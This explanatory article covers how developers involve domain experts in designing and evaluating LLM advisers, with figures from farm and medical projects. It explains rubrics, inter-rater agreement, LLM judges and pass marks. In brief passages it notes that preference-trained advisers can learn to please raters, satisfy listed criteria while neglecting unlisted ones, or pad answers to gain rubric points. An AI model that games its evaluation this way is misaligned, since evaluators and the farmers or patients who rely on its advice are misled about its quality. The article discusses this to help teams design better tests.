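Most papers describe the finished system, so they show little of how experts and developers work together. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. From June to August 2025, Szymanski joined three developers at an American university who were building InstructAI, a chatbot that gives lecturers advice on teaching. The experts were mainly consultants from the university's teaching centre. Szymanski observed the work for 70.8 hours, read the team's messages and interviewed the developers and several experts.

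The team wanted to train the model on real consultations, but recording them could have put lecturers off and damaged the trust they depend on. Instead, the team recruited four people for a small set of staged conversations, but these gave too little material and needed a lot of cleaning. The team then built a simulated lecturer that asked questions in a chat window. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, answered its questions in their own time and produced more than 130 dialogues. This workaround was the first of four practices that Szymanski and colleagues identified.

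The dialogues were useful for testing but too few and too similar for training, so the team augmented them with 1,000 more that software generated in the same style. Nobody had time to evaluate these directly. The third practice was to write the evaluation criteria with experts, in three 90-minute workshops with two experts each. Finally, the team planned to have experts score the chatbot's replies, but the experts found it tedious to read whole conversations and justify every score. The developers took over most of the scoring, with help from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

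Each of these decisions was reasonable given the deadline, but together they moved the experts further from the product. Unchecked synthetic dialogues outnumbered the experts' own by roughly seven to one, and people without teaching expertise were judging the results. A team could still truthfully describe such a project as "expert-informed". Teams can guard against this drift by deciding in advance which steps require an expert and by keeping some of the expert budget for the end.

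The experts joined because they were curious, had the time and were paid. Some wanted to understand the tool before recommending it to lecturers. They also trusted the university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. One was glad to be included as an AI sceptic. Teams that recruit only enthusiasts will miss sceptics, who may be the most likely to notice what the chatbot gets wrong.

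The experts found the work tiring. One managed two or three simulated conversations at a sitting before the problems began to repeat, and suggested speaking instead of typing. In the workshops, people lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria for judging it. They asked to see the criteria beforehand and to watch the scores change as they edited the wording, and both requests would have been easy to meet.

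Szymanski and colleagues followed one team at one university and stopped before the chatbot went into service, so they can't tell whether more expert involvement would have improved the advice. Their account of trust may also be too optimistic for other projects, because the experts were helping colleagues.

### Pay, consent and ownership

One consultant worried about teaching a possible replacement: "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". Most of the experts doubted that a chatbot could do their whole job, because lecturers confide in them, but they still wanted to know where their knowledge would end up.

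Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether a contribution will be used for training, testing or the live service. A licence-style agreement can limit use to research or a single organisation and settle who owns the material. They also suggest credit, authorship or a share in later rights, since an hourly fee doesn't reflect what the knowledge may be worth as the product grows.

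Permission needs to be specific because material tends to be reused. InstructAI's dialogues served as test references and then as patterns for the synthetic training data. Digital Green lets anyone download its set of 11,966 expert-approved answers. This helps other farm services, but an agronomist might reasonably object if she thought she was helping one non-profit and later found her answers in a pesticide seller's chatbot. Her employer may also have a claim to what she writes at work.

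The agreement should also cover withdrawal, and what the team can promise depends on how it uses the expert's material. The team can delete a document from a collection in minutes, but once a model has trained on an expert's answers, removing their influence generally means retraining the model without those answers.

Neither Digital Green nor the InstructAI team has published its pay rates for experts. Hourly pay is safer than pay per answer, which rewards speed. The budget should cover training sessions, meetings and the first round of answers, as well as later corrections, because the knowledge will need updating.

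### Four routes into the adviser

Developers can build expert knowledge into an adviser in four main ways, and a service may combine them. Few projects publish the hours their experts worked, so the times in this table are rough estimates for a medium-sized service.

| Route | What experts supply | Expert time | How the team corrects it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly written instructions | Rules, tone, questions to ask the user | Hours to days | Edit the text | The model lacks the facts or ignores a rule |
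| Document collection for retrieval | Choice and vetting of sources | Weeks, then regular upkeep | Replace the document | The search finds the wrong passage, or none exists |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | Thousands of corrected answers | Months | Correct the answers and retrain | Old facts stay in the model |
| Training on preferences or rubrics | Thousands of choices between answers, or a scoring checklist | Weeks to months, usually on top of another route | Collect new judgements and retrain | The model learns to please the experts |

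The order reflects setup costs, but over several years a document collection can cost more than one round of fine-tuning, because someone has to keep reading the documents.

### Writing the instructions together

Every adviser has a prompt, written instructions that the model receives along with the user's question. An agronomist might want the prompt to tell the model to ask how old the cassava is before discussing herbicides. In many teams she would send that instruction to a developer, who would rewrite it, and she would never see how it changed the answers.

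*LLARS* (Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that lets both people work in the same editor. They write the prompt in separate blocks, each with its own history, so they can undo a bad change without losing the rest. They can click once to send the prompt and a sample case to a model and see the reply. The team can then run every combination of prompts, models and cases. Fifty counselling emails, two prompts and two models give 200 replies, which reviewers rate without knowing which prompt or model produced them.

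LLARS comes from online counselling. In one project, five professionals and an LLM rated 253 email subject lines from 11 models to find the smallest model that could write them adequately. The six experts and three developers interviewed about LLARS liked it, and experts said they learned how to word a task by testing prompts themselves. But Steigerwald and colleagues didn't measure whether answers improved, and the tool handles single replies rather than whole conversations.

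Giving the model written instructions is the cheapest route and the easiest to correct, so most teams should start there. Instructions work well for behaviour, such as asking for missing facts or refusing to diagnose dizzy spells. They can't supply knowledge, since telling the model to give the right dose doesn't tell it what the dose is. A new rule can also change answers to questions it wasn't written for, so the team should rerun its sample cases after each edit.

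### Choosing and maintaining the documents

Facts that change, such as lists of permitted pesticides, belong in a document collection. Most of the AIEP teams in Kenya and Bihar used from a few dozen to more than 100 sources each. Many were manuals and guidelines from CGIAR, Kenya's agricultural research organisation KALRO, governments or international bodies.

Collis and colleagues describe collecting documents as slow, manual work. There is no central catalogue, so teams found material through contacts, and they often had to sign agreements for private documents. Qualified staff had to read even the free ones and discard whatever was wrong, outdated or irrelevant to the region. The AIEP teams also repeated much of one another's work, so Collis and colleagues want a shared collection and advise new projects to sort out their sources first.

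If an agronomist takes two hours to check a manual, checking 100 manuals takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. But the AIEP teams found that curation was never finished. A list of permitted pesticides needs checking far more often than a guide to soil types.

Most good, current material was in English, and translating it didn't make up for the crops or local advice it left out. Sources can also disagree. The Brussels oncologists listed guidelines from three bodies, one European and two American. An expert has to decide which takes priority, or the answer may depend on which passage the search happens to find.

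For small amounts of local knowledge, structured records can work better than long documents. On Kythera, local editors keep separate entries for crops, seasons and dialect terms, and the model looks up the relevant entry. Corrections apply from the next question, and drafts stay hidden until an editor approves them. This makes errors easy to fix, although nobody has formally evaluated the service with users yet.

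A good document is useful only if the system finds it. Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, compared search methods with human experts on the Conservation Evidence database, which summarises research on what works in protecting wildlife. They had an LLM write multiple-choice questions from the database's entries on 2,250 conservation actions. Six experts from the team that maintains the database answered 45 of these questions and identified the page with each answer.

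Keyword search, the simplest method, ranks documents by the words they share with the question, so it can miss a page on "larvae" when the user writes "grubs". Embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and picks the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's. Hybrid search takes the top five results from each method, then uses another small model to compare them with the question and keep the best two.

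| | Right page found, 45 vetted questions | Right page found, 1,867 unvetted questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 71.1% | 61.8% |
| Embedding search | 80.0% | 75.2% |
| Hybrid search | 88.9% | 83.2% |
| Human experts (average) | 87.8% | not tested |

The experts took a median of about 2 minutes 20 seconds per question. The difference in performance between them and hybrid search is too small to be meaningful, but keyword and embedding search both did significantly worse than the experts.

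Better search also led to better answers. On the larger set, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, got 69.8% right without documents, 90.2% with hybrid search and 95.3% when given the correct page. Some of the remaining errors probably came from faulty questions, because the model answered all 45 vetted questions correctly when given the correct page. So when an adviser with a good collection makes a mistake, the team should check what the search found before blaming the model.

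These results probably overstate how well a farm adviser would perform. The models chose from four options and didn't have to write advice. Each question came from a particular page and usually had only one correct source, whereas a farmer's question may need three manuals or have no answer in any of them. The pages were also much easier to search than a folder of scanned manuals would be, because experts had spent years writing them as tidy summaries in a common format.

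### Training on expert answers

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, so that the knowledge is built into the model instead of looked up. In a detailed example from farming, Digital Green grouped real questions from FarmerChat and prioritized the roughly one-fifth of question types that made up 70% of the traffic. For each question, an expert scored the model's answer on accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and fit to the farmer's situation, then corrected it.

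Two reviewers independently scored 20% of the answers, and a senior agronomist settled any difference of more than one point on the five-point scales. Another 10% of the queue was answers the team had already scored, included to check whether anyone's standards had shifted. Answers that recommended banned pesticides or left out required safety instructions were barred from the training data.

This produced 11,966 approved answers covering 60 crops. Software broke them into 110,723 single facts, such as the dose of urea for rice 21 days after transplanting, and sent serious contradictions back to the experts. The developers trained the model to list the facts relevant to a question. A second model turns the list into a friendly reply and adds safety precautions.

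Singh and colleagues don't report how long the corrections took. At five minutes per answer, correcting all 11,966 would have taken about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work for one person, not counting any double-checking.

They tested the models on 1,197 questions kept out of the training. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that the model's answer included, and precision is the share of the model's facts that matched the experts'. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. The results for GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, depended heavily on the training data:

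| Training data | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| 12,000 expert-approved examples | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| 42,000 mixed examples | 39.3% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| 62,000 mixed examples | 23.6% | 54.9% | 33.0% |
| 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |

An expert's answer contained about nine facts on average. Fine-tuning raised the number of these facts the model covered from two or three to four or five, but the model still left out about half of what the experts thought the farmer should hear.

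Precision fell, but Singh and colleagues accept this because they think leaving out a dose or a safety warning is more dangerous than adding something slightly imprecise. This is reasonable if the extra facts are harmless, but the precision score can't show whether they are, because a true fact that the expert didn't mention lowers it just as a false one does. In a separate check for contradictions on 200 pesticide questions, the fine-tuned system, with its second model, contradicted the experts about three times, while the untuned models did so about six times. This is mildly reassuring, but the numbers are too small to establish that the extra facts are harmless.

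Agronomists also compared the two versions of GPT-4o Mini on 308 questions without knowing which was which, and preferred the fine-tuned version 65.9% of the time. They couldn't choose a tie, and only one expert judged each pair, so the real preference may be weaker.

The mixed examples included synthetic material from documents, videos, web searches and other models. Adding this material to the experts' work at first made the model worse, and at 62,000 examples it did worse than with no training. At 130,000, it slightly beat the version trained only on expert answers. Singh and colleagues suspect that the intermediate amounts diluted the experts' work without providing enough data to make up for the noise. Because synthetic answers can make a model worse, a team that adds them to its expert answers, as the InstructAI team did, should test the model with and without them.

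Singh and colleagues didn't compare fine-tuning with retrieval, so their results don't show that fine-tuning is worth the extra cost. They suggest it for stable knowledge and for places where poor connectivity makes retrieval impractical. But GPT-4o Mini runs on OpenAI's servers, so it also needs a connection. Llama 3 8B is small enough for an organisation to run on its own machines, but fine-tuning only raised its recall from 13.4% to 15.1%.

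The bigger drawback of fine-tuning is that the model is harder to update when facts change. Singh and colleagues say that pesticide approvals and pest resistance can change within one to three years. A team can replace an outdated page in a retrieval collection in an afternoon, but a fine-tuned model may keep repeating the old recommendation until someone corrects the training answers and trains it again. They also propose a sensible compromise, which is to fine-tune on lasting principles and retrieve anything that changes quickly.

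### Training on expert preferences

Correcting an answer takes time, and experts often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Digital Green's reviewers also do this, and give their reasons in writing. Preference training turns such choices into a score, r, for each answer, using this formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The chance that an expert prefers answer a to answer b depends only on how much higher a scores. The function σ turns this difference into a probability. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%.

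Developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers so that the scores fit the experts' choices as closely as possible. They then train the adviser to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. At two minutes per choice, 5,000 comparisons take about 170 hours of expert time. To correct the adviser later, developers must collect new comparisons and train it again.

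Because the formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, one answer is preferred even when both are bad. If both recommend a banned pesticide, the model can learn from other differences, such as politeness, but not that the recommendation is wrong. Reviewers therefore need a way to reject both, or a rule like Digital Green's that excludes such answers. The formula also assumes that all experts judge answers on the same scale. If half prefer organic methods and half prefer chemicals, answers recommending each get similar scores, and the model doesn't learn when each is appropriate.

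Long, well-organised and confident answers can also sway experts. If experts rate medical answers without checking the doses, the model learns to write in the style they prefer, whether or not the doses are right. A rubric, a checklist of separate criteria, reduces this problem by making someone check details such as the dose. Another model can then score thousands of answers against the rubric, although the adviser may learn to satisfy the listed criteria while neglecting whatever the experts forgot to include.

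Singh and colleagues used their reviewers' choices to improve the prompts and left preference training to a companion study, so their fine-tuning results don't show how well preference training works. For most teams, it makes sense only after the adviser gets the facts right, as a way to choose between answers that are already safe. Training on ratings from users, who usually can't judge accuracy, carries further risks that a later section covers.

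### What the soybean study says about expert effort

All this work is based on the assumption that more expert involvement produces better advice. The soybean project by Mourtzinis and colleagues is a useful test of that assumption because experts helped at several stages and other experts then judged the result.

The team began with 990 papers published since 2015, removed 92 by hand and gave the remaining 898 to four language models. The models voted on whether each paper met six criteria, such as reporting yields from American fields, and the researchers broke ties. On the sample that people had checked, this method had an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the best single model, which was from OpenAI.

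The gain was largest where the models struggled. In ruling out greenhouse experiments, the four models scored between 0.43 and 0.81, while the version with human tie-breaking scored 1.00. This used people's time efficiently, because they looked only at cases the models couldn't settle. The score may be slightly too high, though, because human reviewers also supplied the correct answers. If they were the same researchers who broke the ties, a tie-break would nearly always count as correct.

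The finished plan then competed with plans from four other AI systems, all responding to the same request for a soybean management plan for American conditions. In a survey, 44 independent soybean experts rated them. These are the shares who rated each plan good or excellent:

| | Overall | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan built with experts | 68% | 77% | 55% |
| Gemini | 79% | 88% | 82% |

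OpenAI's plan got 69% overall, compared with 66% for the plan from Crop Wizard, a farm adviser that uses retrieval, and 57% for Perplexity's. The expert-built plan had the largest share of "poor" ratings for practicality, almost 19%.

So a plan that experts had helped to build lost to one that Gemini made without them. But the study used Gemini Deep Research, which plans its own searches and reads what it finds, so it could draw on far more than 898 papers. The overall gap was also only about five of the 44 raters, and each system produced just one plan. The gap in completeness is harder to dismiss, at about twelve raters.

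Mourtzinis and colleagues think their collection was too narrow and mention that it lacked material on marketing the crop. Research papers also describe trials run by scientists, which may not reflect the problems of a working farm. All the plans covered the whole country, although good planting dates differ between regions. This probably lowered every system's scores.

The ten questions that the experts wrote to guide the plan may also be part of the problem. Most concern pests, diseases or seed treatments, and none directly covers choosing a variety, harvesting or selling the crop. The experts had made sure that the right papers went in, but this screening couldn't add topics missing from the questions.

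Nobody produced the same plan without expert help, so the study doesn't show that the help made the plan worse. It does suggest that the team would have gained more by spending some of the screening time on the outline. An agronomist and a few farmers could have listed what a usable plan must cover, checked the collection for gaps, and added extension guides and farm records. They could also have read the draft before the 44 raters did. Tie-breaking was worth doing, but it raised a score that was already 0.90, while nearly half the raters didn't think the finished plan was complete enough to call good.

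## Setting the standard for a good answer and testing against it

The soybean plan needed a list of what it had to cover, and an LLM adviser needs a similar list for each kind of question it will answer. The team should write this standard before seeing the final results, because otherwise they will be tempted to accept whatever the adviser produces.

First the team collects real questions. Experts write a reference answer to each one, plus a rubric for scoring other answers. They try the rubric on a few dozen of the adviser's answers, measure how often their scores agree, and rewrite whatever caused confusion. The team then freezes the test set and rubric until the next version, and decides what results the adviser must achieve before release.

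### Questions and reference answers

Test questions should keep the users' own wording, even when it has spelling mistakes or leaves out facts, because a tidied-up question is easier to answer. In the AIEP project, agronomists chose some questions themselves and the team drew others from 28,896 that users had asked the five advisers. According to Collis and colleagues, this produced 114 checked questions in English, and the agronomists wrote a reference answer to each.

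The most common questions are often harmless, so a test set that copies ordinary traffic may contain very few questions about pesticides or medicines. The team should add more of these dangerous questions and score them separately, because including them in the overall average would make it a poor guide to the answers users normally get.

The test should also cover everything between the user and the model. Kpodo (2026), in *Beyond the model*, reports a growing view among people who work on farm advisers that testing has to cover the model, the complete system and the processes around it. For a telephone service, this means playing recorded questions down the line, because a typed test would miss speech recognition errors.

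All this takes a lot of expert time. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical test with 2,500 cases, each with a reference answer and 30 criteria. Doctors took about 8 to 16 hours to write each case and another 2 to 4 to check it. At 10 hours per question, a set the size of AIEP's would take one person more than half a year. Farm questions are usually shorter than medical cases and need fewer criteria, so they should take less time.

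A reference answer also shouldn't be treated as the only right one. One agronomist may recommend hoeing and another mulching, and both may be right. Software that counts shared words would score those two answers as different, yet rate "spray now" and "do not spray now" as nearly identical. The AIEP team tried several automatic measures of similarity, and none reached even a low-to-medium correlation with the agronomists' ratings on more than one of the five qualities rated. So experts also have to state which parts of the reference answer matter.

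### A rubric for one question

Rubrics vary in detail, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A holistic rubric gives the whole answer one mark. An analytic rubric, the kind the AIEP agronomists used, gives separate marks for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric lists statements that are each either true or false of the answer. Atomic rubrics take the longest to write, but when two experts disagree, they can see exactly which statement they judged differently.

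*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that drafts medical rubrics, and they work just as well for people writing rubrics. Each criterion should have a yes-or-no answer that doesn't depend on the other criteria. It should contain the actual value, so "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" is better than "mentions the creatinine value". For decisions that affect safety, at least one criterion should check that the answer doesn't make a dangerous recommendation. If experts could dispute the reference answer's conclusion, the criterion should test the reasoning instead. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites education research in which raters interpreted vague criteria differently or fell back on their overall impression.

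The rubric below, for the earlier question "How do I control the weeds in my cassava?", is only an illustration. An agronomist who knows the district would have to set the real criteria and weights. The short reply only asks the farmer how old her plants are, while the long reply gives mostly sensible advice but names a banned herbicide.

| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
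| Asks how old the plants are, or gives advice for each growth stage | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the farmer to weed early, before the cassava shades the ground | +5 | No | Yes |
| Gives a method that needs no purchase, such as hoeing | +5 | No | Yes |
| Sends her to an extension officer for the choice of herbicide | +5 | No | No |
| Uses words a farmer would understand | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a herbicide that is banned in the country | −10 | No | Yes |

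An answer's score is the total weight of all the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights, which is 25 here. The short reply scores (8 + 2) ÷ 25 = 40%. The long reply scores (8 + 5 + 5 + 2 − 10) ÷ 25, which is also 40%.

So a harmless question and a recommendation to use a banned chemical get the same mark. A bigger penalty wouldn't help much, because even a zero for the long reply would lower the average over 200 questions by at most half a percentage point. The experts should therefore list in advance the errors that could cause serious harm if the user acted on them, and the team should count these severe errors separately from the score.

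A score of 40% is also too low for the short reply, because asking the plants' age may be the right first step. To score it fairly, the tester needs to supply the age and grade the conversation that follows.

Experts also have to decide how many criteria to write. In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues found that short lists missed central points while long ones spread the score over minor details, and most of their cases needed 28 to 32 criteria. The models they tested met 60.2% of the general criteria that recur across cases, such as including a disclaimer, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the particular patient's condition. A rubric full of general criteria will therefore make an adviser look better than it is. For a farm adviser, most of the points should depend on the crop, the pest and the place.

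### How criteria change once experts see answers

Experts rarely get the rubric right the first time, because reading answers changes their idea of what a good answer is. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift". An agronomist, for example, might not think to add "does not recommend a banned herbicide" to the rubric until she sees an answer that recommends one.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, studied this drift in nutrition and maths teaching. They asked domain experts and lay users to write criteria for three tasks after reading only the prompt, and again after reading a model's output. Five language models did the same. Experts tended to write criteria about facts and preventing misconceptions that could cause trouble later. Lay users cared more about whether they could use the answer and how it looked.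 The models mostly wrote checks on whether the output followed the immediate instructions.

For the cassava question, an agronomist might ask whether the timing is right, and a farmer whether she can afford the method. A model might check that the answer lists at least two methods, which is easy to verify but gives the team little information. This is a good reason to have a few farmers read the rubric before the pilot.

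After reading the output, experts added criteria in response to its errors and lay users added criteria in response to its gaps, while the models did neither. All three groups' criteria also became more alike, because they were now based on features of the text. This is risky if the text is poor. If every sample answer omits protective clothing, the experts may forget it too.

The experts should write their first criteria from the question alone, then read sample answers and revise. During the pilot they can change anything, as long as they record the reason and rescore the answers they have already graded. Otherwise, they will have graded earlier and later answers by different standards. Once the team has frozen the test set, further changes go into the next version.

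### Why 88% agreement can be poor

In the pilot, at least two experts should grade the same answers without seeing each other's marks. Suppose two agronomists each accept or reject 100 answers:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| A rejects | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 88 answers, which sounds reassuring. But both accept most answers, so they would often agree even if they accepted and rejected at random in these proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

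κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each accept 86% of the answers would, by chance, both accept 74% (0.86 × 0.86) and both reject 2% (0.14 × 0.14), so they would agree on about 76%. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the raters actually agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 0.50, which is only half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

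Reviewers A and B disagree about which answers to reject. A rejected 14, and B accepted six of them. If those six recommend dangerous doses, the team has no usable standard for the answers that matter most.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common bad answers are. If the agronomists had both accepted 44 answers, both rejected 44 and again disagreed on 12, with each rejecting six that the other accepted, they would still agree on 88%, but kappa would be 0.76. So a team should look at the whole table as well as kappa, and shouldn't compare kappas from test sets with very different shares of bad answers.

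Medical studies often use a related measure, macro-F1, which treats one grader's marks as correct and averages the F1 scores for "accept" and "reject". For the agronomists in the table, F1 is 0.93 for accepting and 0.57 for rejecting, so macro-F1 is 0.75. Like kappa, it stops a large number of easy acceptances from hiding disagreement about the rejections.

### What HealthBench shows about disagreement

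The largest body of evidence on expert agreement comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, and weighted each one from −10 to +10. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the scoring.

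HealthBench is impressive in scale but doesn't follow all the advice above. Zheng and colleagues point out that most of its conversations came from models rather than real patients. *GAPS* (2025) criticises its weights because the physicians gave no clear reason for ranking one point above another and didn't tie the weights to the strength of the medical evidence. An adviser's team can avoid this by recording a one-line reason for each large weight.

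To check the scoring, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met 34 criteria that many of the conversations share. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed these 60,896 judgements. Usually two physicians judged whether a given answer met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI had reported agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, which is lower than the 77.5% found in the reanalysis, probably because OpenAI used macro-F1, which falls when most of the agreement is on easy passes.

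Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that strict or careless graders caused the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing an expert whose grades are unusual is unlikely to help much.

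Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain. This makes sense, since two doctors can agree that the evidence is mixed. But if a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, one doctor may picture a baby and the other a ten-year-old.

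Adding the age to the test question would probably make the doctors agree more, but it would also make the test easier than real use, where people leave facts out. It is better to keep the question as it is and tell the graders what a good answer does when the age is missing. A team should still expect plenty of disagreement, because these kinds of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

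Some of the rest may come from experts disagreeing with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice, and for one borderline diagnosis they repeated their first reading only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much this contributed there. A team can check its own experts' consistency by mixing some answers they have already graded back into their queue, as Digital Green did.

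The remedy depends on what the experts disagree about:

- If they read a criterion differently, they should rewrite it. Zheng and colleagues found low agreement on plausible answers that only implied an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan, so a rubric should specify whether implying something is enough.
- If both positions are sound, as with organic and chemical methods, the rubric should accept either.
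- If the official guidance is ambiguous, someone with authority over it has to settle the matter before the adviser answers such questions at all.
- If only one expert sees a severe error, the team should treat it as severe until a third expert has looked.

HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional, tests answers to clinicians rather than patients. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes 525 cases, each with rubrics written by physicians. *Provider Education* (2026), a set of slides about the test, reports that 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed. They chose the cases from 15,079 candidates and deliberately included more of the difficult ones. At least three physicians settled each case.

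HealthBench Professional also adjusts scores for length. Otherwise, a long answer can score higher simply by mentioning more things and so satisfying more criteria. The adjustment matters even more for advice given by telephone, because a farmer has to remember what she hears.

### Can a language model do the grading?

Applying a finished rubric takes a lot of time. To compare five versions of the adviser on 200 questions, with ten criteria per question, someone has to make 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, so teams are keen to use an LLM judge.

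On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 as a judge agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. OpenAI measured its macro-F1 against the physicians at 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 graded responses. The result is stable, but agreement among physicians isn't very high. Borgohain and Mariathas also suggest checking how the judge does on the cases that divide physicians, because the easy ones dominate the overall figure.

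The judge does less well when it has no rubric and has to choose the better of two answers. In an earlier study also led by Szymanski, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), dietitians and clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers in their own fields, and LLM judges did the same. The judges agreed with the experts' overall preference 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Random guessing would give 50%, so the judges had picked up only some of what the experts valued. The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

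The AIEP results are harder to interpret. Agronomists scored several models' answers to the 114 questions for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, actionability and intelligibility. They rated all the models very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. The LLM judge's average ratings were similar or slightly lower, but the correlation between its ratings and the agronomists' was only low to medium. Its ratings therefore reflected the overall quality of the answers but were much less reliable for identifying which answers were better.

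The correlation may be low partly because nearly all the answers were good. When most ratings are near the top of the scale, small differences of opinion are enough to produce a low correlation. Collis and colleagues conclude that a judge can replace experts for a broad assessment, but that finer comparisons need more precise questions and measures. Their conclusion is reasonable for choosing between models. But before release, a team mainly wants to find the few bad answers, and these results don't show that a judge can do that.

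Overall agreement can be especially misleading here. A judge that accepted all 100 answers in the agronomists' table would agree with each agronomist 86% of the time but catch none of the bad answers.

A judge can also be consistently too strict or too lenient. In the Chinese test, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met on a large sample of answers, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. If the pass mark were 50%, the same answers would pass with the physicians and fail with the judge. The judge's strictness affected the ranking of models much less. When Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with a second judge they had trained on physicians' decisions, the two judges shared four of their top five models. So developers may be able to use a judge to compare versions even when its scores are no use for an absolute pass mark.

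Zheng and colleagues improved a judge built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by training it on more than 52,000 physician-labelled examples. Its average macro-F1 against the physicians rose from 0.777 to 0.826, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5.1. The two groups of physicians averaged only 0.772 with each other. The trained judge had probably learned what most physicians would say, and individual physicians sometimes differ from the majority. Few farm projects could afford that many labels, though, and the trained judge would also learn any mistake the physicians shared.

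Bavaresco (2025) recommends validating LLM judges carefully against human judgements before using them. Experts should grade a few hundred answers without seeing the judge's marks. The team then compares the judge with the experts, and the experts with one another, on each important criterion. For severe errors, the team should track the share of expert-rejected answers that the judge also rejected. The team must repeat the comparison whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt. It can also correct the judge's scores statistically, which the section on audits covers.

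### Leaving the choice of criteria to experts

An LLM judge does better with a narrow question such as "does this answer recommend hoeing?" than with "is this answer good?" *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) bases its method on this difference. Experts decide what an answer must contain, and the model only checks whether the answer contains it.

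In Dietz's prototype, an expert reads answers from several systems in random order, with their names hidden. She highlights what she finds important or writes a note. The model turns her note into a clearly worded item, which she can edit, and she labels it "must have", "should have" or "avoid". Before she commits to the item, the tool shows her which existing answers it would match and quotes the relevant lines. If an item on early weeding also matches answers that only mention weeds, she can see that the wording is too loose.

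Dietz gives two reasons for not letting the model choose the criteria. One is circularity, because the model may reward answers that sound like its own. The other is automation bias, which is a particular risk when experts are short of time. For example, an expert might approve 30 model-written criteria in ten minutes without really setting the standard.

*The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)* (Gren and Dobslaw, 2026) also puts experts in control but gives the model a larger role. Experts define the adviser's scope and limits and maintain the documents. They then test it through a dialogue in which the model proposes cases. For a hospital intake system, it might suggest cases involving patients with several insurers or children whose parents have divorced. The experts accept, reject or add to these cases. After release, they keep checking the service and turn every problem they find into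 a new test.

Dietz would probably object that these suggestions steer the experts. But experts also forget things, and divorced parents, for example, are easy to overlook. If the experts finish their own list before the model suggests additions, the team can get most of the benefit of both the experts' independent judgment and the model's suggestions. The team can also record whether each item came from the experts or the model.

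Neither proposal has much evidence yet. Dietz describes a prototype without measuring whether it produces better tests, and Gren and Dobslaw report only early trials. In their experience, a system needs three to five rounds of correction before experts accept it. The first rounds usually uncover missing documents or bad searches, and later ones deal with tone and unusual cases. They also found that few experts know how to manage a set of tests, so developers should give them a tool that needs no programming.

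### Setting the pass mark

Human experts wouldn't reach a pass mark of 100%. Zheng and colleagues had doctors write answers to 285 of their cases, and other doctors scored those answers with the same rubrics. The answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The models scored between 39.6% and 52.1% on the full test, even with GPT-5.1 as a strict judge.

This doesn't mean that the models are better doctors. A busy doctor writes a short answer and leaves out what seems obvious, while a model can write a page and gain points for the extra detail. The same caution applies to OpenAI's report that its models outscored physicians on HealthBench. A team should therefore have a few experts answer the test questions under normal working conditions, without seeing the reference answers, and use their scores to judge what is realistic. If good agronomists average 60%, a pass mark of 90%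 may only reward long answers.

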